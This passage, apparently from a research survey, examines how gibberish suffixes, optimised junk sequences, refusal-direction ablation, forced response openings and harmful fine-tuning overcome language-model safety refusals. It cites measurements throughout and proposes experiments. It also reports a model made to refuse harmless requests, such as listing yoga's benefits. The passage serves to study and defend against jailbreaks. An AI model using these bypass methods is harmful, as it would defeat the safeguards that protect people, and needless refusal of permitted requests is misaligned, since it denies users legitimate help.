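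Duan and colleagues also tried to show that the strings preserve more than keywords. They kept only the 70 per cent of tokens in each mathematics problem that most influenced the model. Llama 3 70B then answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly, against 75 per cent with the fitted strings. However, in the example they print, the shortened problem is missing a number that the fitted string retains. A model cannot solve a problem without its numbers, so this is not a fair test of keywords.

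The fitted strings were also useful for training. The researchers took 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, shortened the instructions and replaced them with fitted strings. They left the answers readable and fine-tuned three base models on these pairs. In a standard comparison of responses, these models beat versions trained on the readable instructions 47 to 52 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent means equal quality. On a separate set of questions, Llama 3 70B scored 0.75 after training with fitted strings and 0.76 after training with readable instructions. It scored 0.63 after training with random tokens or no instructions. Much of the benefit evidently came from the answers, but fitted strings gave most of the further improvement that readable instructions did.

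In another test, models trained on mathematics problems written as fitted strings solved 32 per cent of new problems written the same way, compared with 21 per cent for models trained on readable problems. The strings therefore share something a model can learn, although the model might only be learning to ignore certain kinds of noise.

These results show that unreadable strings can be highly informative, but not whether junk sequences are. Those strings started as the original text with its words shuffled, and the search aimed to preserve the meaning. When the researchers started without the original words and excluded them from the search, the results were much worse. Junking starts from exclamation marks rather than a shuffled request. Its search can still pick up words related to the target, as it apparently did with "seven" and "emojis" in one of Rando and Vaiter's examples, but the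 method does not guarantee this.

### Readable prompts that seem irrelevant

*Spurious Prompts* tests irrelevance directly, using readable instructions that seem unrelated to the task. A language model wrote prompts in the style of rituals, archives or night watches, and a filter rejected any that contained a word banned for that task. The banned words for mathematics included "equation", "calculate" and "number". Over three rounds, the search tested the remaining prompts on sample questions, kept the best five and asked for variations on them.

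On Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting prompts averaged 73.2 per cent across seven sets of questions. PromptWizard, an optimiser that does use information about the task, averaged 68.0 per cent, and the best general-purpose prompt averaged 60.1 per cent. The advantage was smaller on two of the three other models, and PromptWizard scored slightly higher on OLMo 3 7B.

The filter removed words, but a prompt can still give instructions without those particular words. The model that wrote the prompts was told to "subtly induce a disciplined response style", and every prompt had to ask for a direct answer and a final line in a set format. Such requests are relevant to almost any question. The format may matter a good deal, because a scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong if it fails to locate the answer. With the general-purpose prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47 and 83 per cent on school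 mathematics problems that should be easy for a model of its size, which suggests that some of its lost marks had little to do with mathematics. But format cannot be the whole explanation. On a set of mystery stories, a prompt with only the format rule left the smallest model near chance, and adding a role, a duty and a tone of voice improved its accuracy substantially.

The hints were more obvious when the aim was to make a model always choose option A. The directions for writing those prompts included suggested phrases such as "discard all alternatives that follow", which, in front of a multiple-choice question, amounts to an instruction to choose the first option. On a set of difficult science questions, the prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.2 per cent for a plain command. But when the aim was to make it answer with prime numbers, which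 is hard to suggest through a story about a night watch, the prompts succeeded 15 per cent of the time and a plain command 66 per cent. One would expect this pattern if the prompts worked by hinting at the desired behaviour.

To show that the prompts were irrelevant, the researchers compared numerical representations of each prompt and a description of the task. The prompts were about as far from the task description as random text on other subjects. But this measures only similarity of topic, and the prompts were still relevant in function. An instruction to discard the alternatives can affect how a model answers a science exam without resembling a description of the exam.

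Their gibberish versions support the same conclusion. These were mostly invented tokens but could keep the format rule and about 20 ordinary English words, including a request to answer directly. On the science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55 per cent with gibberish and 54 per cent with readable prompts, so the story did not improve accuracy. With gibberish, though, the model chose option A only 57 per cent of the time, so removing the readable hints removed most of the effect on how often it chose A.

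### Testing whether a junk sequence encodes its subject

A junk sequence might contain a recognisable version of the harmful subject, or it might make the opening likely in a way unrelated to meaning. The simplest test would be to show a person or a language model one junk sequence and all 50 of Rando and Vaiter's targets, and ask which target the sequence belongs to. Random guesses would be right 2 per cent of the time. Translations and synonyms in the sequence would help the guesser, but words such as "Sure", which many of the targets share, would not. A high score would show that the sequences contain clues to their subjects, but not that the model relies on those clues.

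A second test, following Duan and colleagues, would put the sequence inside a harmless question that asks which of four subjects the text concerns. If the model chose correctly much more often than 25 per cent of the time, the sequence would carry information about its subject that the model could use for other purposes. Failure would be harder to interpret, since a sequence fitted to one position in the chat template might not work in another.

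Replacing words in a string would show whether the model uses the apparent clues. If a word for one subject were replaced with a word for another and the response changed to the new subject, as it did with Phoenix and Toronto, then the word was contributing its ordinary meaning. If the response became a refusal or nonsense, the word might have mattered only as part of an arbitrary combination. Since a single change often stops a gibberish string from working, researchers would need to compare related replacements with unrelated ones at the same position.

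The most direct test would be to repeat the search without any token related to the subject, in any language. A control search would exclude the same number of unrelated tokens. If only the first search failed, junk sequences would need words about their subjects and would be best described as garbled requests. If both searches succeeded equally often, the sequences would not need recognisable words for their subjects, although combinations of fragments might still convey the subject.

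## Measurements inside the model

The experiments described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. With an open model, researchers can also record the numbers it computes in between and check whether gibberish weakens a refusal the model was about to give. They have done this for gibberish suffixes, but apparently not for junk sequences, which may never bring the model close to refusing.

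### Activations, attention heads and linear probes

A transformer keeps one vector for each token in its input. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds another vector to it. The numbers in the vector after a given layer are the token's activations at that layer. The final activations at the last token before the response determine the probabilities for the response's first token.

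Two kinds of component, feed-forward networks and attention heads, add to the vectors. A feed-forward network processes one token at a time, while each attention head in a self-attention layer adds a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens. A string in the user's message can therefore influence the response only through attention heads, and researchers can block particular routes through the heads to see which ones matter.

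A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If a probe can separate prompts about sport from prompts about cooking, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two subjects, although the model may not use that information.

### How researchers find the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one feature of the activations that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and averaged the activations over each set at the same layer and token position. The candidate direction is the difference between the two averages:

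$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They calculated this difference for every layer and every template token between the instruction and the response. They then used a separate set of instructions to choose the difference that controlled refusal most and changed the model's other behaviour least.

To remove the direction, they subtracted from each activation vector *x* the part that lies along it:

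$$x'=x-(x\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

Here *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. The operation is like removing the north–south part of a journey and keeping the east–west part. They added *r* to the activations to strengthen the direction.

Both interventions worked on all 13 chat models the researchers tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing many harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, a change to the weights equivalent to removing the direction raised Qwen 7B's rate of harmful responses from 7 to 79 per cent. Llama 2 7B's rate rose from 0 to 23 per cent with Meta's standing instructions in place, but the edited model reached 80 per cent without them. The researchers could not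 fully explain that gap.

They chose the name "refusal direction" for what the direction does, and acknowledge that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger.

### Whether one direction is enough

Several later studies dispute that refusal has a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of prompt that a model might decline, including requests for help with crime, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. On Gemma 2 9B, the typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

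However, adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. The differences were clearer when the researchers removed a direction. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of prompts that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities.

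*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports families of directions in activation space that control refusal. In every model it tested, it found up to five basic directions, and any mix of them in positive proportions also strengthens refusal. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) instead found several directions that point almost the same way, and suggests that refusal may occupy a region of the space.

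Recognising harm may also be separate from refusing. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, adding a harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing whether it judges the instruction harmful.

These studies are consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that removing one direction disables most safety refusals. But they make measurements along one refusal direction harder to interpret, because a model with little activity there may still be close to refusing for another reason.

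### What a gibberish suffix does to refusal

Arditi and colleagues also measured how gibberish after a harmful request affects the model's activations along their refusal direction. They used one suffix that reliably overcame refusals in Qwen 1.8B Chat and 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They ran each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, and read the activations at the last token before the response.

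The refusal direction was strong after the plain requests. It stayed strong after the random suffixes, so unreadable text alone was not enough to weaken it. After the effective suffix, it was about as weak as after harmless instructions.

The researchers then identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request. When the effective suffix was added, they attended mostly to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply. The heads probably no longer collected enough information about the request to trigger a refusal. The researchers acknowledge that this part of the study covers only one suffix and one small model.

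It is less clear whether a suffix also hides the harmfulness of the request. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work by another group in which suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. *HARC* (2026), however, reports that jailbreaks in general suppress both the harmfulness and the refusal directions before the response begins. The two groups may have measured different directions, or the effect may depend on the attack.

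### The route from the suffix to the response

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025), a much larger study, traced how the suffix's influence reaches the response. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each fitted to a single harmful request, and tested every suffix on 741 requests, for a total of nearly 900,000 combinations. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 per cent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 per cent.

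In 1,000 successful attacks, researchers blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text after it. Almost every attack failed when they blocked attention to the last few template tokens, which sit between the user's message and the response. Blocking attention to the response only occasionally stopped an attack.

The suffix must do more than make the model begin with an agreeable word. When the researchers supplied an agreeable opening themselves and blocked the same route again, more than 60 per cent of the attacks still failed for most suffixes.

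A reverse test used 300 pairs of attacks, each pairing a failed attack with a successful one on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. The template tokens therefore account for most of the effect, at least for this model.

To compare the influence of different parts of the input, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. In each layer, the attention output at the last template token is a sum of contributions from all the tokens up to that point. If *Y* is the total and *Y<sub>T</sub>* is the contribution from one part of the input, the score of that part is

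$$D_T=\frac{\langle Y_T,\,Y\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the total is (4, 0), the sum of (3, 2) from the suffix, (0.4, −1) from the request and (0.6, −1) from the template. The suffix then scores 0.75, the request 0.10 and the template 0.15, which add up to 1. The components at right angles to the total (2, −1 and −1) cancel out and do not affect the scores.

Across 30 harmful requests, the gibberish suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as historical facts, formatting instructions, handwritten jailbreaks and other text put in the same place. In some layers, almost all of the attention output came from the suffixes and almost none from the request.

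Suffixes with higher scores also tended to work on more requests. In a sample of 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at layer 20 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The relationship persisted when the researchers used only attacks that had ended in refusal, so a high score is not simply a consequence of success. But the correlation is moderate, and suffixes with similar scores can differ considerably in how many requests they work on.

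The score also measures only how much the suffix contributes, not what that contribution contains. A suffix might succeed by drowning out the request, or by carrying something like an instruction to comply. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave this question to future work.

Other jailbreaks may well work differently. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods, and trained probes to predict from a prompt's last token whether an attempt would succeed. On methods included in their training data, the probes were at least 70 per cent accurate for all five models. On other methods, average accuracy was typically below 70 per cent and often below chance. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit different features. The result is only suggestive, because probes may also fail on new methods if they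 learned to recognise the wording of familiar ones, but it is a reason not to assume that junk sequences work the way suffixes do.

### Optimised and natural prompts compared

Melamed and colleagues examined activations in the second half of their 2025 study of evil twins, unreadable prompts that have nearly the same effect as readable ones. They used the same models as in the first half, none larger than 3 billion parameters. Most of the prompts were ordinary instructions or passages, so the results concern gibberish in general rather than refusal.

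For each layer, researchers ranked the activations at the last token by how much their averages differed between natural and optimised prompts. They then trained probes on only a few of the highest-ranked activations. Even these sparse probes distinguished the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy, which may be useful for detecting attacks.

The study's controls make it hard to say what the probes detected. Probes were close to chance at telling natural prompts from those labelled "random" in the paper. This is surprising if the random prompts were strings of random tokens, which should be as easy to recognise as evil twins. A more useful control would compare evil twins with equally unlikely strings that have no particular effect. If a probe could not separate the two, it would be detecting strange text rather than control over the model.

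Even a probe that perfectly separated the two kinds of prompt would not prove that the model processes them by different mechanisms. A probe could easily distinguish French questions from their English translations, although the model may use the same knowledge and much the same computation to answer both. Two inputs can differ in many ways that do not affect the output, and a probe can separate them using any one of these differences.

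Removing activations is a better test of whether they matter. Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activations to zero and measured how much the ten most likely next tokens changed. They expected a larger change for evil twins, because replacing a single token disrupts them more easily than it disrupts natural prompts. In most layers, though, the removal affected both kinds of prompt about equally, and much more than removing random activations did. The activations that distinguish evil twins therefore also matter for ordinary text. This is evidence against a mechanism used only by gibberish, but it is not decisive, because the ranking could have missed the activations that such a mechanism depends on. Melamed and colleagues also cite an earlier study of two OPT models that did find that optimised prompts activate distinct pathways.

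Finally, they compared each evil twin with its original layer by layer. They converted the last token's activations at every layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the final one, and calculated the divergence between the two prompts' probabilities. In instruction-tuned models, the pairs were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. Base models showed larger differences in the early layers and the same late convergence.

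The convergence partly results from how the researchers chose the prompts. They searched for strings with matching outputs and discarded pairs whose outputs differed too much, so the predictions at the final layers had to be similar. The divergence in the middle layers is more informative, but the conversion into probabilities was designed for the last layer and may distort earlier ones. The results are consistent with a model that represents two unlike inputs differently at first and then derives the same continuation from both.

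### Junk sequences may leave nothing to suppress

The suffix studies explain how gibberish can weaken a refusal that a readable request would otherwise cause. In Arditi and colleagues' study, eight attention heads stop attending to the request, and in Ben-Tov and colleagues' study, the suffixes outweigh it. A junk sequence has no request to outweigh, so its dominance score would be high by default and would reveal little.

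The sequence could lead the model to produce the target text in at least three ways. It may act as a garbled request, where the model detects the harmful subject but other tokens suppress the refusal. The model may not detect a request at all, and so never come close to refusing. Or it may show a strong refusal signal and produce the target text anyway.

The obvious measurement is the strength of the refusal direction at the last template token after a junk sequence, and again after the model has processed the first words of the target text. Researchers could compare these values with those for the same task in plain words, a harmless request and a random string of the same length. This would take little compute because Rando and Vaiter have already found junk sequences for open models. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published such measurements.

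A strong refusal reading before the response would support the third possibility. A weak reading would not distinguish between the first two, because both predict it. Measuring the harmfulness direction could help distinguish them, since a garbled request should raise that reading and an unrecognised one should not. Researchers could also delete tokens one at a time. If deleting a token strengthened refusal, that token had probably been suppressing it. If refusal was already weak with the initial 100 exclamation marks and stayed weak throughout the search, there was probably nothing to suppress.

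A chat model that receives gibberish may reply that it does not understand, and the search has to overcome that reply as well as any safety refusal. Joad and colleagues found that removing the safety direction only partly eliminates refusals of incomplete and ambiguous requests. Measuring only that direction could therefore miss the kind of refusal that gibberish is most likely to cause.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which breaks activations down into simpler features, found that refusal features are most active on the final template tokens. This supports taking the first reading there. The second reading is more difficult because the model is in the middle of a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that safety information is hard to separate at the last generated token but becomes clear if one reinserts the template's marker for the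 assistant's turn and reads the activations there. A careful study would use both positions.

### Readings taken after forced first words

The closest existing measurements come from attacks that keep a readable request and force the first words of the response. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked a refusal score and a harmfulness score through 572 such attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Both scores are built from directions in the activations that make certain words more likely, such as "sorry" for refusal and "illegal" for harmfulness. A score of 0 is the average for harmless prompts, and each unit is one standard deviation.

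| Score | Outcome | Start of forced words | End of forced words | Average while the model continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Attack succeeded (383) | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal | Attack failed (189) | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness | Attack succeeded (383) | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness | Attack failed (189) | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In successful attacks, the refusal score fell almost to the level of harmless prompts, while the harmfulness score stayed clearly above that level. The model apparently still represented the subject as harmful when it was no longer close to refusing. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model writing a refusal will score high on words such as "sorry". The gap at the start of the forced words, 2.16 against 1.57, is more interesting because it appeared before the model had written anything.

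If the scores followed the same pattern when a junk sequence was followed by the target's first words, harmfulness would rise and refusal would stay low. But in these attacks the model had already read a harmful request, which is reflected in the scores before the forced words. After a junk sequence, the target's first words may be the first recognisable sign of harm.

Readings taken at this point also depend on the words themselves. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) measured the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B along a harmfulness direction at the start of the response. The reading was 2.80 when the model responded to harmful requests normally and 0.22 when Kwon forced an agreeable opening. A forced opening that announced a fun fact lowered the reading further, to −0.82, so the drop to 0.22 does not by itself show that the attack suppresses the signal. A junking study would need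 the same control, with the target's first words and a harmless opening each tested after three inputs: the junk sequence, a plain request and a random string.

Kwon also tested why a forced opening continues to affect the rest of the response. When Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the response to the opening, the refusal rate rose from 3 to 24 per cent. Blocking the same amount of attention to other tokens gave a refusal rate of 1 per cent. In the base version of the model, which has no safety training, blocking attention to the opening cut the rate of harmful content from 64 to 25 per cent, while the control left it at 64. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave a similar result. Much of the opening's effect therefore seems to come from a language model's ordinary tendency to continue the text it is given, which would also operate after a junk sequence.

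## What safety training changes and what it leaves alone

Kwon's experiments suggest that safety training preserves language models' ordinary tendency to continue text that has already begun. This training consists of changes to next-token probabilities. Whether junking is surprising depends on which probabilities change, after which inputs, and how far into a response.

### How refusal examples and preferences move probabilities

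The simplest safety training uses pairs of a harmful prompt *x* and a refusal *r*. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce

$$L=-\sum_{t}\log p(r_t\mid x,\,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

A junking search minimises the same kind of loss as safety training, but it changes the input instead of the weights. The safety training loss has no term for harmful text. Training makes harmful openings less likely only because the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to one. If training raises the probability of a refusal's first token from 0.05 to 0.97, all other first tokens share the remaining 0.03.

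Preference training also uses responses that the model should avoid. In one common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each prompt comes with a refusal *r* and a harmful response *h*, and the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(r\mid x)}{p_0(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(h\mid x)}{p_0(h\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the model before this training, *σ* is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets the scale. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If *β* is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 10 nats and lowers that of the harmful response by 30, the bracket becomes 40 and the loss falls to 0.02.

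The loss depends only on the probability of the whole response, so all 30 nats could come from the first token. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates its own responses, and training reinforces those that score well under a second model fitted to people's comparisons of responses.

All three methods optimise an average over the prompts that the developers chose. That average doesn't include gibberish unless someone puts it in the training set, so the effect of training on responses to inputs outside that set depends on how the new weights generalise.

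### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a response safety training changes the model's behavior. They call alignment shallow if it mainly alters the first few output tokens. In an extreme case, training could reduce the first token of a harmful response to probability 0 but leave the rest at probability 1 given that token. The whole response would then have probability 0, but anyone who made the response begin with that token would receive the rest.

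Researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 with its safeguards removed to write harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. They fed these answers, token by token, to the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. At each position, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' next-token probabilities. For both models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

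This measurement doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because an aligned model has also learned to chat. Later tokens are also generally easier to predict, and two models tend to agree on predictable tokens however they were trained. Qi and colleagues therefore also tested what happens when someone supplies the opening of the model's response.

Aligned models begin their refusals in very few ways. On these instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of the time. The researchers started the base models' responses with such openings and let the models continue. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

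| Base model | No opening | "I cannot" | "I cannot fulfill" | "I apologize" | "I apologize, but I cannot" | "I am unable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6 | 16.4 | 5.4 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 14.1 | 1.0 | 3.9 |

Starting their replies with a few words of refusal made the base models look almost as safe as the aligned ones, whose rates of harmful responses were 0 and 2.1 per cent without a supplied opening. Pretraining data contain many refusals, and a text that begins by declining rarely goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its visible effect by making the model start with those words.

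The reverse test gave a less extreme result. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat produced a harmful response 42 per cent of the time, rising to 57 per cent with 40 tokens. Most of the loss of protection came within the first five tokens, but many responses still weren't harmful after 40, so Llama 2's training had evidently affected somewhat more than the opening of its answers.

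Further evidence comes from undoing the training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, and six updates to the weights raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. The model's predictions for the first few tokens of its responses changed most. In a separate experiment, they penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples then produced a rate of 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent without the penalty, so protecting the opening was enough to preserve most refusals of plain requests.

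### Why the training stays near the start

Qi and colleagues point out that the training data lack responses that begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, because people don't naturally write responses that way. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for how it would continue one.

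Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation based on the size of the training updates. Training on a refusal example pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05. A base model already continues a refusal well once it has begun, so most of the learning concerns the refusal's first tokens.

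Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both refusal examples and DPO. They assume that the base model is almost certain of each next token beyond some position, and show that training then barely changes the probabilities there. Their measurements fit the assumption only loosely. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum. The proof also requires smaller updates the longer training lasts, which limits the total change in the weights. It is a better explanation of why early tokens change first than of why later ones would never change.

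*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds the cause in weak updates at later positions, but attributes them to position itself. In its account, early tokens influence every later prediction, so many terms of the loss contribute to updating the weights behind them, while longer contexts dilute the signal for later tokens. Training on a refusal with a surprising word near the end would help to separate the two accounts. That word should produce a large update if predictability matters, but a small one if position does.

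The missing-data explanation still holds alongside both of these accounts. Even if the model learned every token of every refusal perfectly, all the later tokens would follow a refusal opening, so the model would get no practice at stopping after a harmful one. DPO does include harmful responses, but only as text to make less likely, and its training signal on their later tokens is also weak when the model can easily predict them.

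### Training a model to recover

If missing examples are the problem, adding them should help. Qi and colleagues made 256 training examples that each combined a harmful instruction, the beginning of a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal directly followed the instruction. Otherwise, it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Such examples seldom arise by themselves because the abrupt switch from answer to refusal reads unnaturally. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on these examples and on ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier responses, to keep its behaviour stable.

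The divergence from the base model rose at later positions, as intended. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. The table shows how often several attacks produced harmful responses, in per cent.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
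| Gibberish suffix, same harmful instructions | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Gibberish suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, same harmful instructions | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The training nearly eliminated the effect of a supplied opening but only halved the success of gibberish suffixes on the same instructions. If suffixes worked solely by forcing an agreeable opening, the two rates should have fallen by similar proportions. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found evidence that suffixes do more than this. The gap may also arise because a search can adapt to the retrained model, while a supplied opening is fixed.

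Lyu and colleagues repeated the remedy, using 50 tokens of harmful text in each training example. The protection weakened beyond that depth, with harmful responses rising from 3.8 per cent at 25 supplied tokens to 20.9 per cent at 100. It was also weaker when harmful text appeared partway through a refusal, where 18 to 34 per cent of responses were harmful. Training on that situation as well reduced the rates to between 3 and 6 per cent. In each case, the model became most robust to the kind of context it was trained on. All these examples contained a readable harmful request, and neither study tested a junk sequence.

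### Fine-tuning and preference training compared

Models that refuse equally often can differ greatly in how easily gibberish overcomes the refusal. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested gibberish suffixes on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), which appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. Six models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had been through preference training for safety, while the other seven had learned only from example responses.

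The researchers used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to find 20-token suffixes, each meant to work on 25 harmful requests, and measured how much a suffix raised the share of harmful responses. Suffixes fitted to Vicuna and Guanaco, which lack preference training, sometimes worked on other models of that kind. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one of the Starling models, the average increase was zero. Suffixes fitted to one size of Llama 2 did not reliably work on the other size. Even suffixes fitted directly to Llama 2 13B raised its share of harmful responses by an average of only four percentage points, or one request in 25.

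Meade and colleagues then examined models aligned by fine-tuning alone. They made one themselves by training the Llama 2 base model on responses from Llama 2 7B Chat. Without a suffix, it gave harmful responses to 0.2 per cent of requests across five safety tests, compared with 0 per cent for the model it imitated. Yet the fine-tuned models as a group were much more vulnerable to suffixes, so training a model to imitate another's refusals does not seem to make it as robust. The search found effective suffixes for the fine-tuned models in fewer steps, and most of those suffixes also worked on requests outside the search.

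One possible reason is that preference training directly lowers the probability of harmful responses, while refusal examples lower it only by raising the probability of refusals. But the models also differ in the amount of safety training they had and the data it used. The robustness may not be specific to harmful text. In Cherepanova and Zou's experiment, Llama 2 was harder to control than Vicuna by about the same amount for harmful and harmless targets. Meta's training may have made the model less responsive to gibberish of any kind.

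Later work disputes how rare transfer is. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports that suffixes often work on requests and models they were never fitted to. It identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with transfer, one of which concerns the request without the suffix. A junk sequence has no separate request, so that property has no obvious counterpart in junking.

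The low rates for Llama 2 and Gemma are compatible with the much higher rates in Rando and Vaiter's study, because Meade and colleagues needed one suffix to work on many requests, whereas Rando and Vaiter fitted a separate sequence to each target. Rando and Vaiter's search succeeded on more than half of the targets for both models, so preference training did not prevent junking. Running the same junking search on Llama 2 7B Chat and on its fine-tuned imitation would give a more informative comparison, but nobody has done this.

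### Models that reason before they answer

Some newer training methods have the model write a judgement before it responds. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B to describe the user's intent, write a label such as "comply" or "refuse", and then reply. Ma, Liu and colleagues accept that a short span of text near the start largely determines the response, and they use that span for a decision that a simple rule can check.

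They repeated the per-token analysis, comparing the trained model with one that had the same instructions but not the training. The divergence extended over the positions where the model normally writes its assessment, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens. It peaked near the usual position of the decision and then faded. However, the researchers measured it on responses by the original chat model, which contain neither an assessment nor a decision. The peak therefore shows only that the models differed most at about that distance into the text, not that they differed while making a decision. Both models had also already had safety training, whereas Qi and colleagues compared base models with aligned ones.

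Their interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the model's assessment and label with their own on the final turns of 104 conversations that led up to a harmful request. When the label was "refuse", even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time. When it was "comply", the untrained models' safety fell sharply, while the trained ones remained far safer. Training had therefore affected the reply as well as the label. In another test, the researchers forced a refusal label and then supplied the beginning of a harmful reply. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama model's protection faded gradually, but the trained Qwen model was only slightly better than its untrained version, and the difference shrank as the supplied text grew longer.

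Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before the answer, so their output doesn't begin with a refusal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *SAVeR²* that such a model may reveal harmful details in its reasoning even if its final answer refuses. They trained models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, using separate rewards for assessing safety in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content throughout, keeping the reasoning and answer consistent, and giving a useful answer. They report better safety than earlier methods and fewer refusals of harmless requests, without a loss of general reasoning ability. These results don't show how far into a response the training changes the model's probabilities.

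The difference between the trained and untrained Llama models suggests that shallowness depends partly on the training method. Neither study shows much about gibberish, because both methods teach a model to identify harmful intent and the harmful prompts used in training contain such intent. It is not known what either kind of model would write as its assessment of a junk sequence.

### What it means to separate refusal from likelihood

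A refusal is a likely sequence of tokens, so refusal and likelihood are not separate mechanisms. The probabilities of all possible responses to a single input add up to 1, so if refusals have a total probability of 0.96, all other responses, including harmful ones, share the remaining 0.04. A separation between refusal and likelihood can appear only in a comparison of different inputs.

It can be defined with a quantity that compares a model before and after safety training. For a harmful target text *y* and an input *x*, let the suppression be

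$$S(x)=\log p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\text{aligned}}(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i(x)$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the part of the difference that arises at the target's *i*-th token. Suppose that the base model gives a harmful opening a probability of 0.2 after a plain request and the aligned model gives it 0.0002. The suppression is then 6.9 nats. If the two probabilities after some other input are 0.8 and 0.6, the suppression is only 0.3 nats.

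Refusal is separate from the likelihood of harmful text, in this sense, if *S*(*x*) is large when *x* is a recognisable request for *y* but small when *x* is another input that makes *y* likely. The model has learned when to refuse, and the probability of the harmful text outside those conditions has changed little. Separation is a matter of degree, so the probability need not stay exactly the same.

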